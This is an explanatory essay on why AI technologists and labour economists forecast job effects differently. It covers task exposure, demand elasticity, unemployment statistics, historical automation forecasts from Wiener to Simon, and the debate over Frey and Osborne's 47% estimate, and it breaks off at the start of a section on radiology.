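# Why technologists and labour economists forecast AI's effect on jobs differently, and who works across both fields

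## The steps from an AI ability to a change in employment

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs come mostly from economists and from technologists, the researchers, engineers and company leaders who build or study AI systems. Their estimates often differ widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) places this view in the "alarmed" camp. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts AI's reach at only about 5% of output, even on optimistic assumptions about the technology, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

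Amodei's figure measures jobs and Acemoglu's measures production, so they do not directly contradict each other. Much has to happen after a machine becomes able to do a piece of work before a person loses a job.

### Which economists

In public debate, "economist" refers to people in several fields. The American Economic Association's *JEL Classification Codes Guide*, which sorts research by subject, gives separate codes to labour economics, macroeconomics and economic growth. Labour economists study employment, wages and how workers and firms respond to change. The entries under their code in Fed in Print's *Browse By Jel Classification*, a catalogue of Federal Reserve research, include labour demand, skills, pay and retirement. Growth economists study why output rises over decades. Macroeconomists study the whole economy over shorter periods, including inflation, interest rates and recessions.

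Their tools differ too, and this affects what each can forecast. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, begin with the classic growth model, in which a single formula describes the economy:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), and L is labour. A stands for technical progress, which growth economists measure as total factor productivity, or output relative to all inputs combined. Workers receive the same fraction of income, 1−α, however fast A rises. Full employment is also an assumption of the model, so a growth economist can use it to work out how quickly wages might rise but not to forecast unemployment. In later versions, technology can shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

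Labour economists more often work with tasks, which are single activities within a job, such as reading a scan or drafting a letter. In the task framework, a firm compares the cost of using a worker or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. As AI improves or gets cheaper, firms give more tasks to machines.

A person's field does not determine their forecast. Tawil counts the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks labour could become "optional for the economy", among those who are alarmed. Tawil also reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to take decades.

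### Five steps

Any forecast of job effects passes through five steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. What AI can do, at what quality and cost.
2. Which tasks in existing jobs those abilities cover.
3. Whether firms and workers adopt AI for those tasks, and how fast its use spreads (economists call the spread diffusion).
4. How demand for the affected workers responds.
5. What happens to employment and wages across the economy, once people have searched, moved, retrained or retired.

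Researchers usually use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for those tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics combines five outside data sources to sort occupations into four categories of exposure. Three are theoretical scores of what AI could do in each occupation, and two draw on observed use. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agency warns against reading the categories as forecasts of employment, wages, adoption or the replacement of workers.

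Lee (2026) writes in *Position*, a paper for machine-learning researchers, that "capability does not imply adoption". Lee lists costs, available data, rules, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance among the factors that decide whether anyone uses AI for a task it can do.

Once firms adopt AI, it can both lower and raise demand for workers. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers when automation lowers costs and people buy more of the same product or of something else. The technology can also raise demand for workers by creating new tasks in which people have an advantage. Tawil gives an example in which the displacement effect is larger. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per employee rises, but automatic checkout does not lead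 shoppers to buy more groceries, so the shop has three fewer jobs.

Even economists often give little attention to the last step. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that in the basic task models, displaced workers move straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay. Modellers compare the economy before and after the change and leave out the time between, when people are looking for jobs, lack the right skills, or hold out for their old wage.

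### A thousand workers

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers on equal hours. AI can do 60% of their work, and employers use it for half of that. AI then saves 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 300 workers' worth of hours. This calculation covers only the first three steps, so it doesn't show how many jobs would be lost.

Even as a count of hours saved, 300 may be too high. Tawil notes that when a system gets 99% of cases right, a person may still have to check all of them. If checking and correcting take a third of the time saved, the saving drops to 200 hours.

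Leave it at 300. The old amount of work now needs 700 people, and what happens next depends on customers. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Assume, to keep things simple, that wages are the occupation's only cost, that the AI is free, and that firms pass the whole saving on, so that the price drops by 30%. If the elasticity stays constant all the way down, the number of workers needed is 1,000 × 0.7^(1−elasticity):

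| Price elasticity | Output, compared with before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 700 |
| 0.5 | 120% | 837 |
| 1 | 143% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 171% | 1,195 |

The same AI system, with the same adoption, can therefore eliminate 300 jobs or add nearly 200. The result also depends on the share of costs that goes to wages. If that share is only half, the price falls by 15%, and with an elasticity of 1 there is work for about 824 people. Keeping all 1,000 employed would require an elasticity of about 2.2.

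Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the make-up of a job matters as well as the elasticity, because a job with many tasks leaves more for the worker to do when AI takes one of them. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes a lawyer who hands 90% of the job to AI. The remaining 10% could grow to fill the day, as the lawyer spends more time understanding clients and testing strategy. Or there could be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

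The effect on employment also depends on how the saving of 300 workers' labour is spread across employers. "Half adopted" could mean that every employer uses AI for half of the tasks it can do. It could also mean that employers of 500 of the workers use it for everything it can do and now need only 200 people, while the rest change nothing. The total saving is the same, but in the second case the adopters can undercut their rivals, and the next jobs to go may be at firms that never bought any AI. Where the saving is spread thinly, employers may be unable to cut any jobs, because a clinic with one receptionist, for example, still needs someone to do the remaining seven-tenths of the work.

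The effect on employment also depends on how employers use the saving. They could keep all 1,000 people and shorten a 40-hour week to 28. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that, across an economy, 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same total hours of work. Employers have so far shown little interest in the shorter week. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Manos, the technology chief of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who cut eight hours of work to two and now expects to get 20 hours' worth done.

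Employers who do want fewer staff don't have to dismiss anyone. If 10% of the 1,000 workers leave voluntarily each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation falls below 700 during the fourth year. The people who lose out are those who would otherwise have been hired, and layoff counts don't include them. Human-resources executives describe a similar pattern, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). They see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

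Finally, losing 300 jobs in one occupation does not mean the economy has 300 fewer jobs. Tabarrok puts normal monthly turnover in the United States at roughly 5 million jobs created and 4.8 million destroyed. Some of the 300 workers will find other work, possibly at lower pay, and others will give up looking.

### What "job loss" can mean

Checking a forecast against the unemployment rate is difficult because the rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, plus people waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. The labour force consists of the employed and the unemployed, and the labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population in it. Someone who stops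 looking therefore leaves the labour force. So does a displaced worker who takes a training course without applying for jobs, since training does not count as active search. A person who does even a few hours of paid work in the survey week counts as employed.

In a hypothetical town of 16,000 adults, the labour force is 10,000, of whom 400 are unemployed, so unemployment is 4% and participation is 62.5%. Then 300 people lose their jobs, which leaves 9,300 in work whether or not those 300 look for new ones. If they all look, unemployment rises to 7% and participation stays at 62.5%. If they all give up looking, unemployment rises only to 4.1% and participation falls to 60.6%.

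The unemployment rate can fall even when employers cut jobs. In November 2026, US employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell to 4% because the labour force shrank by 178,000 and the participation rate fell to 61.8% (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Rainey (2026) wrote in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment had fallen for "the wrong reason" and that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year.

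That last number is probably misleading. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates every January without revising the older data, which puts a break in the series. With the break removed, the labour force grew by 337,000. Berger also treats much of the month's puzzle as noise, since the job count and the unemployment rate come from different surveys. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The month's figures are therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of AI on employment.

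Pay can change independently of employment. According to Rainey's figures, hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, so an hour's work bought less even though unemployment was low. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can also move separately from both employment and pay. If output grows by half and total pay grows by a fifth, a labour share of 60% falls to 48%, even though nobody has lost a job and the average worker is better off.

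Forecasters who use the same words may have different outcomes in mind. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes a *Wall Street Journal* panel of 16 economists. Five said AI would lead to net job loss, eight said no change and two said growth. Chandar was one of the five, but took the question to be about labour-force participation over about 50 years among people of prime working age. Chandar expected participation to fall mainly because people would be rich enough not to need a job. This was also a conditional forecast, which assumed that everything apart from AI would carry on as before. Chandar does not believe that will happen.

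### What each side leaves out

Economists often complain that technologists jump from the first step to the last. Someone posts a demonstration of AI doing one task, and people conclude that the whole job will disappear. The economist Albrecht wrote in *You are not a horse* that this inference "skips about fifteen steps". The skipped steps Albrecht mentions include working out the full cost of using the system, counting its errors, and whether customers trust it.

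The opposite complaint is that economists treat AI as if it had stopped improving. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, in a working paper that ProMarket summarises, argue that economic models give too much weight to what AI can do now and neglect how much of a job it may eventually be able to do. Lee says more mildly that economists estimate effects from conditions they have already observed, and that it is hard to extrapolate from those when the tasks themselves are changing. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* openly adopts a related federal assumption, that technology displaces workers more slowly than technologists expect. History supports that assumption, but AI itself has a short history, so the assumption may not hold for it.

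Together, the complaints amount to a testable claim that technologists tend to know what AI can do but skip the later steps, while economists know the later steps but treat AI's abilities as fixed. "Skip" may be too strong, because the case for alarm, as Tawil lays it out, includes premises about adoption and new jobs as well as capability. It is fairer to ask how much evidence supports those premises.

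A simpler explanation is that the two groups disagree only about the first step, AI's abilities. A commenter on the online essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* thought that economists and the essay's readers differ only in the abilities they expect from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Chandar, who has seen economists argue about this firsthand, thinks people disagree about capabilities less than one might expect. One way to test the explanation is to have both groups assume the same AI abilities and see whether their job forecasts still differ.

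## Who makes the predictions, and why

People without training in labour economics have made many of the best-known predictions about machines and jobs. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned a union leader about factories without employees. More recent warnings have come from company leaders such as Amodei and from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who warned about radiologists.

There are several possible explanations. People who build machines may see new abilities before anyone else does. Startling claims may spread further than cautious ones because they attract reporters, investors and politicians. Economists may have little to publish about a new machine because their preferred methods need data on what has already happened. The early cases give each explanation some support, but they also include an economist who sounded the alarm and a founder of AI who dismissed it.

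### Seeing the machine first

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had recently published *Cybernetics*, a book on communication and control in machines. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. The letter is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). A large company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He was certain of the technical design to recommend, a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from light sensors and thermometers and drives moving shafts. Sensors on the shafts would feed their positions back into the computer so that it could correct its output.

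Factories could mass-produce this equipment and program it for many different jobs. Wiener expected it to lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years. He thought large-scale unemployment might follow within two years if a war forced industry to replace workers who had been called up.

Wiener described computer-controlled manufacturing decades before it was common, and he was thinking about it partly because a manufacturer had asked his advice. That fits the idea that builders see a technology's abilities first. His forecast of unemployment had much less support. In the letter he infers disastrous unemployment directly from the empty factory, without discussing prices, new products or where the displaced workers might go.

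The crisis did not come when Wiener predicted. The Korean War began in 1950, and US unemployment was only about 3% when it ended, although the war took far fewer people out of industry than the Second World War had. In February 1966, well into his ten-to-twenty-year window, the rate was 3.8%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

Many factory workers did lose their jobs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online essay that checks his forecast, quotes an estimate of more than a million in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But unemployment across the economy rose very little over the following decades. The essay argues that Wiener ignored standard economics, in which workers no longer needed to make one product move on to making others. Some commenters disagree, pointing out that Wiener's worst case assumed machines that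 could replace the judgement of an average person, which nobody had built yet. If they are right, Wiener's main error was about the speed of the technology, which a technologist should have had an advantage in predicting.

Other technologists expected just as much from machines but were not alarmed. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he wrote that people should welcome this, since most of them would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He found it paradoxical that they feared it instead, and gave one economic and one psychological reason for the fear. Like Wiener, Nilsson expected machines to take over a great deal of work, but he thought the difficulty was in moving to an economy that needed less human labour. He was less optimistic in a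 later essay, *The Future of Work*, where he wrote that his own concern about AI was its effect on employment.

### Who gets heard

Wiener does not seem to have been after money. He turned the company down "unconditionally" and offered to help the union for free. The press was still interested in him. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts that the *New York Times* commissioned an essay from him in 1949 on the "ultimate machine age", asked for two rewrites, and did not print it for decades. TIME's *Science* column was soon calling him a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. This attention better explains why the public heard about automation from a mathematician than why he spoke up.

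Political attention peaked in the 1960s. On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation, weapons and civil rights. The White House replied, and the magazine *Advertising Age* printed the memorandum in full. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the economist Robert Theobald, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic and a science writer prepared it. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and two more economists, Ben Seligman and Gunnar Myrdal.

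The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, was creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from jobs, it said, they would not be able to buy what the machines could make. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It accused conventional economists of denying or ignoring the problem.

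The committee used labour-market data. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. The signatories also noticed that the labour force participation rate was falling as people gave up looking for work. They estimated that over 8 million people without work wanted it, twice the official count of the unemployed. But they wrongly assumed that demand could not catch up. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and within two years unemployment had fallen to about 4%.

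Before that happened, Congress had asked for an investigation, and in August 1964 Johnson signed a law creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes a growing "automation panic" among the press and public in those years, and the essay's subtitle describes the government as "enlisting economists" to address it. These economists became involved after the alarm had begun, and they held only two of the commission's fourteen seats, filled by its chairman, Howard Bowen, and the growth economist Robert Solow. Reuther was also a member, as was Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers.

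Political interest in automation seems to have followed the unemployment rate as much as the technology. Unemployment was about 5% when Johnson signed the law. By the time the commission reported eighteen months later, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4%, while computers had become no less capable. Bowen acknowledged in the introduction that public concerns had shifted.

The early cases offer little evidence about the influence of investment, since Wiener refused the only commercial approach he mentions in his letter. The leaders of today's AI companies do have a financial motive, because a product that can replace expensive workers is worth more to investors. Their public statements about jobs have also changed over the past two years. These are reasons to look for other evidence, though they don't make the leaders' forecasts wrong. Joel Becker, a former economics researcher,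 points out in *Economists, mobilize* that the forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically within a few years also include experts without a direct monetary stake.

### Evidence that arrives late

*Technology and the American Economy*, a 1966 commission report, is a good example of how economists approach a new technology. The commission admitted that it could not know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power, so it looked at what it could measure. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. The commission concluded that progress had sped up, but without a sharp break.

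They also looked at how long inventions take to affect the economy. One study for the commission, by Frank Lynn, covered 20 major innovations and found that the average time between a basic discovery and a product on sale fell from 37 years before the First World War to 14 after the Second. The commission thought a large economic effect might take another five years. Anything that was going to have a major effect by 1976 would therefore already be in commercial development, where investigators could find it. This is a sensible way to look ten years ahead, as Congress had asked, but it is little use for longer forecasts.

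On unemployment, the commission relied on simple arithmetic. When output per hour rises, the same production needs fewer hours of work, and a growing labour force adds more people who need jobs. To keep unemployment steady, output therefore has to grow at this rate:

required growth = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours per worker

The commission put annual growth at 2.8% for output per hour and 1.9% for the labour force in the years ahead, and the annual fall in hours at 0.3%. On those figures, the economy had to grow by about 4.4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. It had grown by slightly more than 4.5% a year since 1960, and unemployment had fallen. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment had risen. The commission blamed this on weak demand, not faster automation. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work",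 provided that the government keeps total spending high enough.

Reuther and four other members added a comment that the report lacked urgency. They did not dispute the economics. They agreed that the coming decade's problems were solvable and thought the obstacles were political.

Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought the commission had missed the main question. Reviewing its report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he imagined a national commission on the future of horses, meeting in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had been rising since counts began, reaching about 20 million in 1910. Farm animals were working fewer hours, and each horse had more oats to eat. A commission that extended these trends would have predicted more and better jobs for horses, perhaps especially in farming because the tractor had not yet appeared,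 but cars, trucks and tractors later replaced most horses.

The usual productivity statistics would have been misleading even as tractors replaced horses. Suppose ten horses work a farm that produces 100 tonnes of grain, and a tractor replaces five of them. Output per horse doubles from 10 tonnes to 20, so horses appear to have become more productive just as half of them lose their work. Leontief still objected to measuring productivity this way in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979), which he based on testimony to Congress. More government spending would not have helped the horses, since farmers would have spent the money on tractors.

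Leontief wrote that people "conceivably could" be replaced by machines, as horses were, but would never allow it because they can vote. He also remarked that a horse with stocks and bonds would have done very well. He saw the issue as how national income would be split between workers and owners, which he thought politics would increasingly decide. Horses had few uses once engines could pull, but people can do many kinds of work, so the comparison applies fully only if machines can do nearly all of them.

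Still, his criticism of the method was good, because a steady trend in employment can't be used to predict a machine that doesn't exist yet. Academic publishing adds further delay. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which organises much of American academic economics, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, and the resulting book came out in 2019. It dealt mainly with systems that did one task well. In the *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek describe how general-purpose language models and AI agents have arrived since then.

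This explains why economists who work with employment records say little about future AI, but not why economic theorists would also say little, since a theorist can assume any machine and work out the consequences. Leontief, for example, asked what tractors that replace people would do to wages without needing any data on such tractors.

### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, won both the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the Nobel Prize in economics. He still got automation wrong, so knowing both subjects is not enough.

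Simon was extremely bold about the abilities of machines. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind in the "visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on the extreme changes that the two men expected within about ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in an online collection of AI forecasts, traces the quotation to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*.

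He was calm about jobs. In 1960 he wrote an essay on whether machines would be managing corporations by 1985, and answered in terms of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. Richard Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) gives the example of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. If that person's lead is larger in management, it can still make sense for the colleague to do all the secretarial work. In the same way, people can keep jobs alongside machines that outperform them, as long as the machines are scarce enough to be worth more on other tasks.

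Simon thought that people had already lost most of their advantage over machines as a source of power and in simple, repetitive work with the eyes and hands. He thought they kept their greatest advantage in using the brain to solve many kinds of problems, the senses and hands to work flexibly, and the legs to cross rough ground.

The economic historian Robert Heilbroner disagreed in a March 1966 review of Simon's book, arguing that automation threatened long-run unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon expected the average American family to have an income of $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the passage in which Heilbroner extended the trend to $112,000 in 2045 and asked whether people would go on wanting more. If they stopped, rising productivity would mean less work.

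Simon's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books that May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but said they had not displaced them from the labour market as a whole. After half a century of rapid technical change, unemployment was below 4% and falling. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" set the level of employment. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the atomic bomb. He also trusted people to think of reasonable ways to spend the $112,000.

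His forecasts about machines and incomes both failed. In 1985 no machine could do all the work a person could. US consumer prices rose about sixfold between 1966 and 2006, so $28,000 would have been roughly $170,000 in 2006 money, more than twice the average family's income.

Simon's forecast about employment held, since computers did not cause mass unemployment, but not for the reason he gave. He had expected people to stay in work even when machines could do everything people could, and that situation never arose. The employment record up to 1985 therefore can't show whether he was right about it. Neither can the evidence in his letter, because the machines of the previous fifty years had each taken over only part of what people do.

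Langlois, an economist writing in 2002, thought that the 1960 essay had held up "remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI. He argued that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines as narrow specialists, so people would increasingly do the work that calls for judgement in ambiguous situations. The general-purpose models that Agrawal and colleagues describe, which can replace people as well as assist them in many professions, are evidence against this prediction. Simon, by contrast, expected general machines far too early.

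In 1966, Simon, a founder of AI, was reassuring readers about jobs while Leontief, a leading economist, was warning them. Simon cited the commission's report in support of his view, and seven months later Leontief attacked it in the same magazine. Much of their disagreement came from their different time horizons. Simon wrote that he was concerned with his own generation and his children's, while Leontief wanted to know whether a long and comfortable trend could suddenly reverse.

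### Economists' silence about very capable AI

The possibility that Simon raised is serious again, but for years few economists wrote about it. One exception was an economist who had studied the subject for nearly a decade before writing in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. At the 2017 conference, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he saw little that people could do that computers would not eventually do as well.

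In September 2025 the NBER held a workshop on the question at Stanford. The organisers told participants that economists needed to "radically increase our attention to AI". They asked the speakers to "suspend disbelief" and assume a technology like the one Amodei has described, with millions of AI systems that match or surpass the world's best minds at almost all mental work and run 10 to 100 times faster. Each speaker then had to work out what this would mean for one area of economics. The organisers had to ask for this, which suggests that the exercise was unusual.

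Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, heard several explanations for the silence at the workshop, including the fear of seeming credulous to colleagues. Cunningham had a similar worry when writing *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), an essay about AI that can do every task a human can. Cunningham expected everyone to see the essay as a waste of time, because economist friends would find the ideas "so obviously wrong" and AI friends would find them "so obviously right".

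Becker, who works with Cunningham, also thinks that reputation matters. He urges economists to risk being thought cranks by their colleagues, and says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree that the profession should treat AI as an emergency. If many people hide the same opinion because each believes the others disagree, a few who speak up can encourage the rest, as Becker hopes. His evidence is weak, since he doesn't say how many professors he means and he is openly campaigning. But because tenured professors are very hard to fire, the ones he describes must be worried about their standing rather than their jobs.

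Many economists may doubt that AI will become very capable. An economics professor who commented on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* says that colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a "normal technology", a tool in people's hands, which leaves nothing special to study. Cunningham finds a more explicit version of this assumption in recent papers that predict modest effects on growth because tasks only people can do will limit the gains from automating the rest. These papers in effect predict that AI able to do every task is decades away, and Cunningham asks what justifies that confidence.

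Others doubt that economists would have much to add. Cunningham quotes the economist John Horton, who is "not sure economists are all that insightful about very big picture stuff". Horton's example is that many of the best post-war economists judged the Soviet Union's future less accurately than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, a fringe anti-communist group. This modesty is reasonable, but when economists decline to make long-range forecasts, the public hears mostly from people who are less modest. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, written after a conference on AI in October 2025, Cunningham listed the need for more forecasts of economic effects among the points that kept coming up.

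Academic career incentives may also matter. A commenter on *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, an online discussion of economists' long-range forecasts, suspects that economics journals favour established topics. If this guess is right, it would affect young researchers most, because they need publications to get a permanent post.

Some of the economists who take very capable AI most seriously have left academic economics. Becker observes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI are more or less former academics. Their departure makes university departments look more sceptical than the profession as a whole. It also adds few job forecasts, because those who leave may stop seeing jobs as the main question. Becker thinks the three most important questions are how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, whether and how soon something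 like superintelligence would follow, and what the policy response should be. He thinks labour questions matter mainly where they affect what the AI companies will be able to do.

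## Exposed tasks and lost jobs

The most common mistake in technologists' job forecasts, and the one economists complain about, is assuming that AI will eliminate a job because it can do one of the tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that reading a scan is only one part of a radiologist's job. AI may still eliminate a particular job, but testing the AI alone can't show that it will.

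Several studies have estimated how much work machines could do, and readers often mistake the results for forecasts of unemployment. The best-known estimate is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation.

### Where the 47% came from

The number comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to know how many existing American jobs computers could take over. Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made this assumption out of date, since a program with enough data can learn tasks that nobody can write rules for, such as driving. They expected automation to reach almost everything except work that ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and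 handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creativity, and dealing with people.

They started with descriptions of 702 occupations in O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

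To cover the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. On manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb rates low and open-heart surgery rates high. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate how likely an occupation with given ratings was to be automatable. The classifier gives each occupation a score f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

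P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes about 88%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It averaged almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it.

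Finally, they classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high-risk and added up the people working in them. The total was 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, including most work in transport and much of office support. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk occupations were those that resembled, on nine ratings, the ones a group of researchers in Oxford thought machines could take over completely.

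Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, so their method did not account for new kinds of work. They gave the timing as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

Elsewhere in the paper they were less careful. They suggested that the probabilities could serve as "a rough timeline" and wrote that workers in high-risk occupations were likely to be replaced relatively soon, which gave readers some reason to expect heavy job losses.

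The qualifications mostly disappeared in public debate. The labour economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, describe how the 47% figure stoked fears that technology would put a large and growing share of people out of work. Other researchers applied the American scores to occupations in their own countries and produced further alarming estimates, including 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. Arntz and colleagues criticised the study, but their own summary also dropped its "perhaps" and referred to jobs that machines could do "within the next 10 to 20 years".

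### The same scores, person by person

Arntz and colleagues objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. People with the same job title often do quite different work, and machines usually take over particular tasks rather than whole occupations.

They therefore turned to the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The survey asks individual workers what they do in their jobs. Arntz and colleagues assigned the American respondents the Frey and Osborne probabilities for their occupations, then estimated how those probabilities varied with people's reported tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. The probabilities tended to be higher for jobs that involved a lot of selling, exchanging information or using the hands, and lower for jobs that involved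 cooperating with colleagues or influencing people. The researchers used these relationships to calculate a new probability for each person.

They kept the 70% threshold, but now only 9% of American workers were above it. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Two occupations help to explain the drop. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, so all of them count towards the 47%. But Arntz and colleagues, using another survey, found that only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 92% chance, the share is 4%. If working with other people protects a job, Arntz and colleagues' method would count closer to 24 of every 100 bookkeeping clerks as at risk, rather than all 100.

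The threshold makes the difference look larger than it is. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were mostly very high or very low, while the probabilities for individual workers were more often in the middle. A worker whose probability falls from 75% to 65% drops out of the count, although their outlook has barely changed. Some of this shift toward the middle is a side effect of the statistical method. When researchers predict a score from characteristics that only partly explain it, the predictions bunch together more than the original scores, so fewer pass a high threshold.

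The two studies therefore differ in whether they count occupations or individual jobs, not in what they assume machines can do. The 9% comes from the same 70 labels as the 47%, so if the Oxford researchers misjudged the technology, both numbers are wrong.

A later OECD study estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were highly automatable and another 32% faced a smaller but substantial risk, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). Together, the two groups make up 46% of jobs, close to the estimate that started the argument.

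Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their 9% figure as expected job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. They cited earlier research which found that most of the adjustment to computers came from changes in people's tasks within occupations, rather than from some occupations shrinking while others grew. They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, though they expected most of the harm to fall on less-educated workers.

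That conclusion doesn't follow from the 9% alone. Suppose ten clerks each spend 40% of their time on work a machine can do. None of their jobs is fully automatable, so none would count as high-risk, but the employer may now need only six clerks. A job can also survive even though a machine could do all of it. The share of fully automatable jobs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on job losses.

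### Radiology since 2016

Radiology has provided the longest and most public test of a technologist's prediction about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He had helped to develop deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years because it could learn from much more experience, though he allowed that it might take ten.

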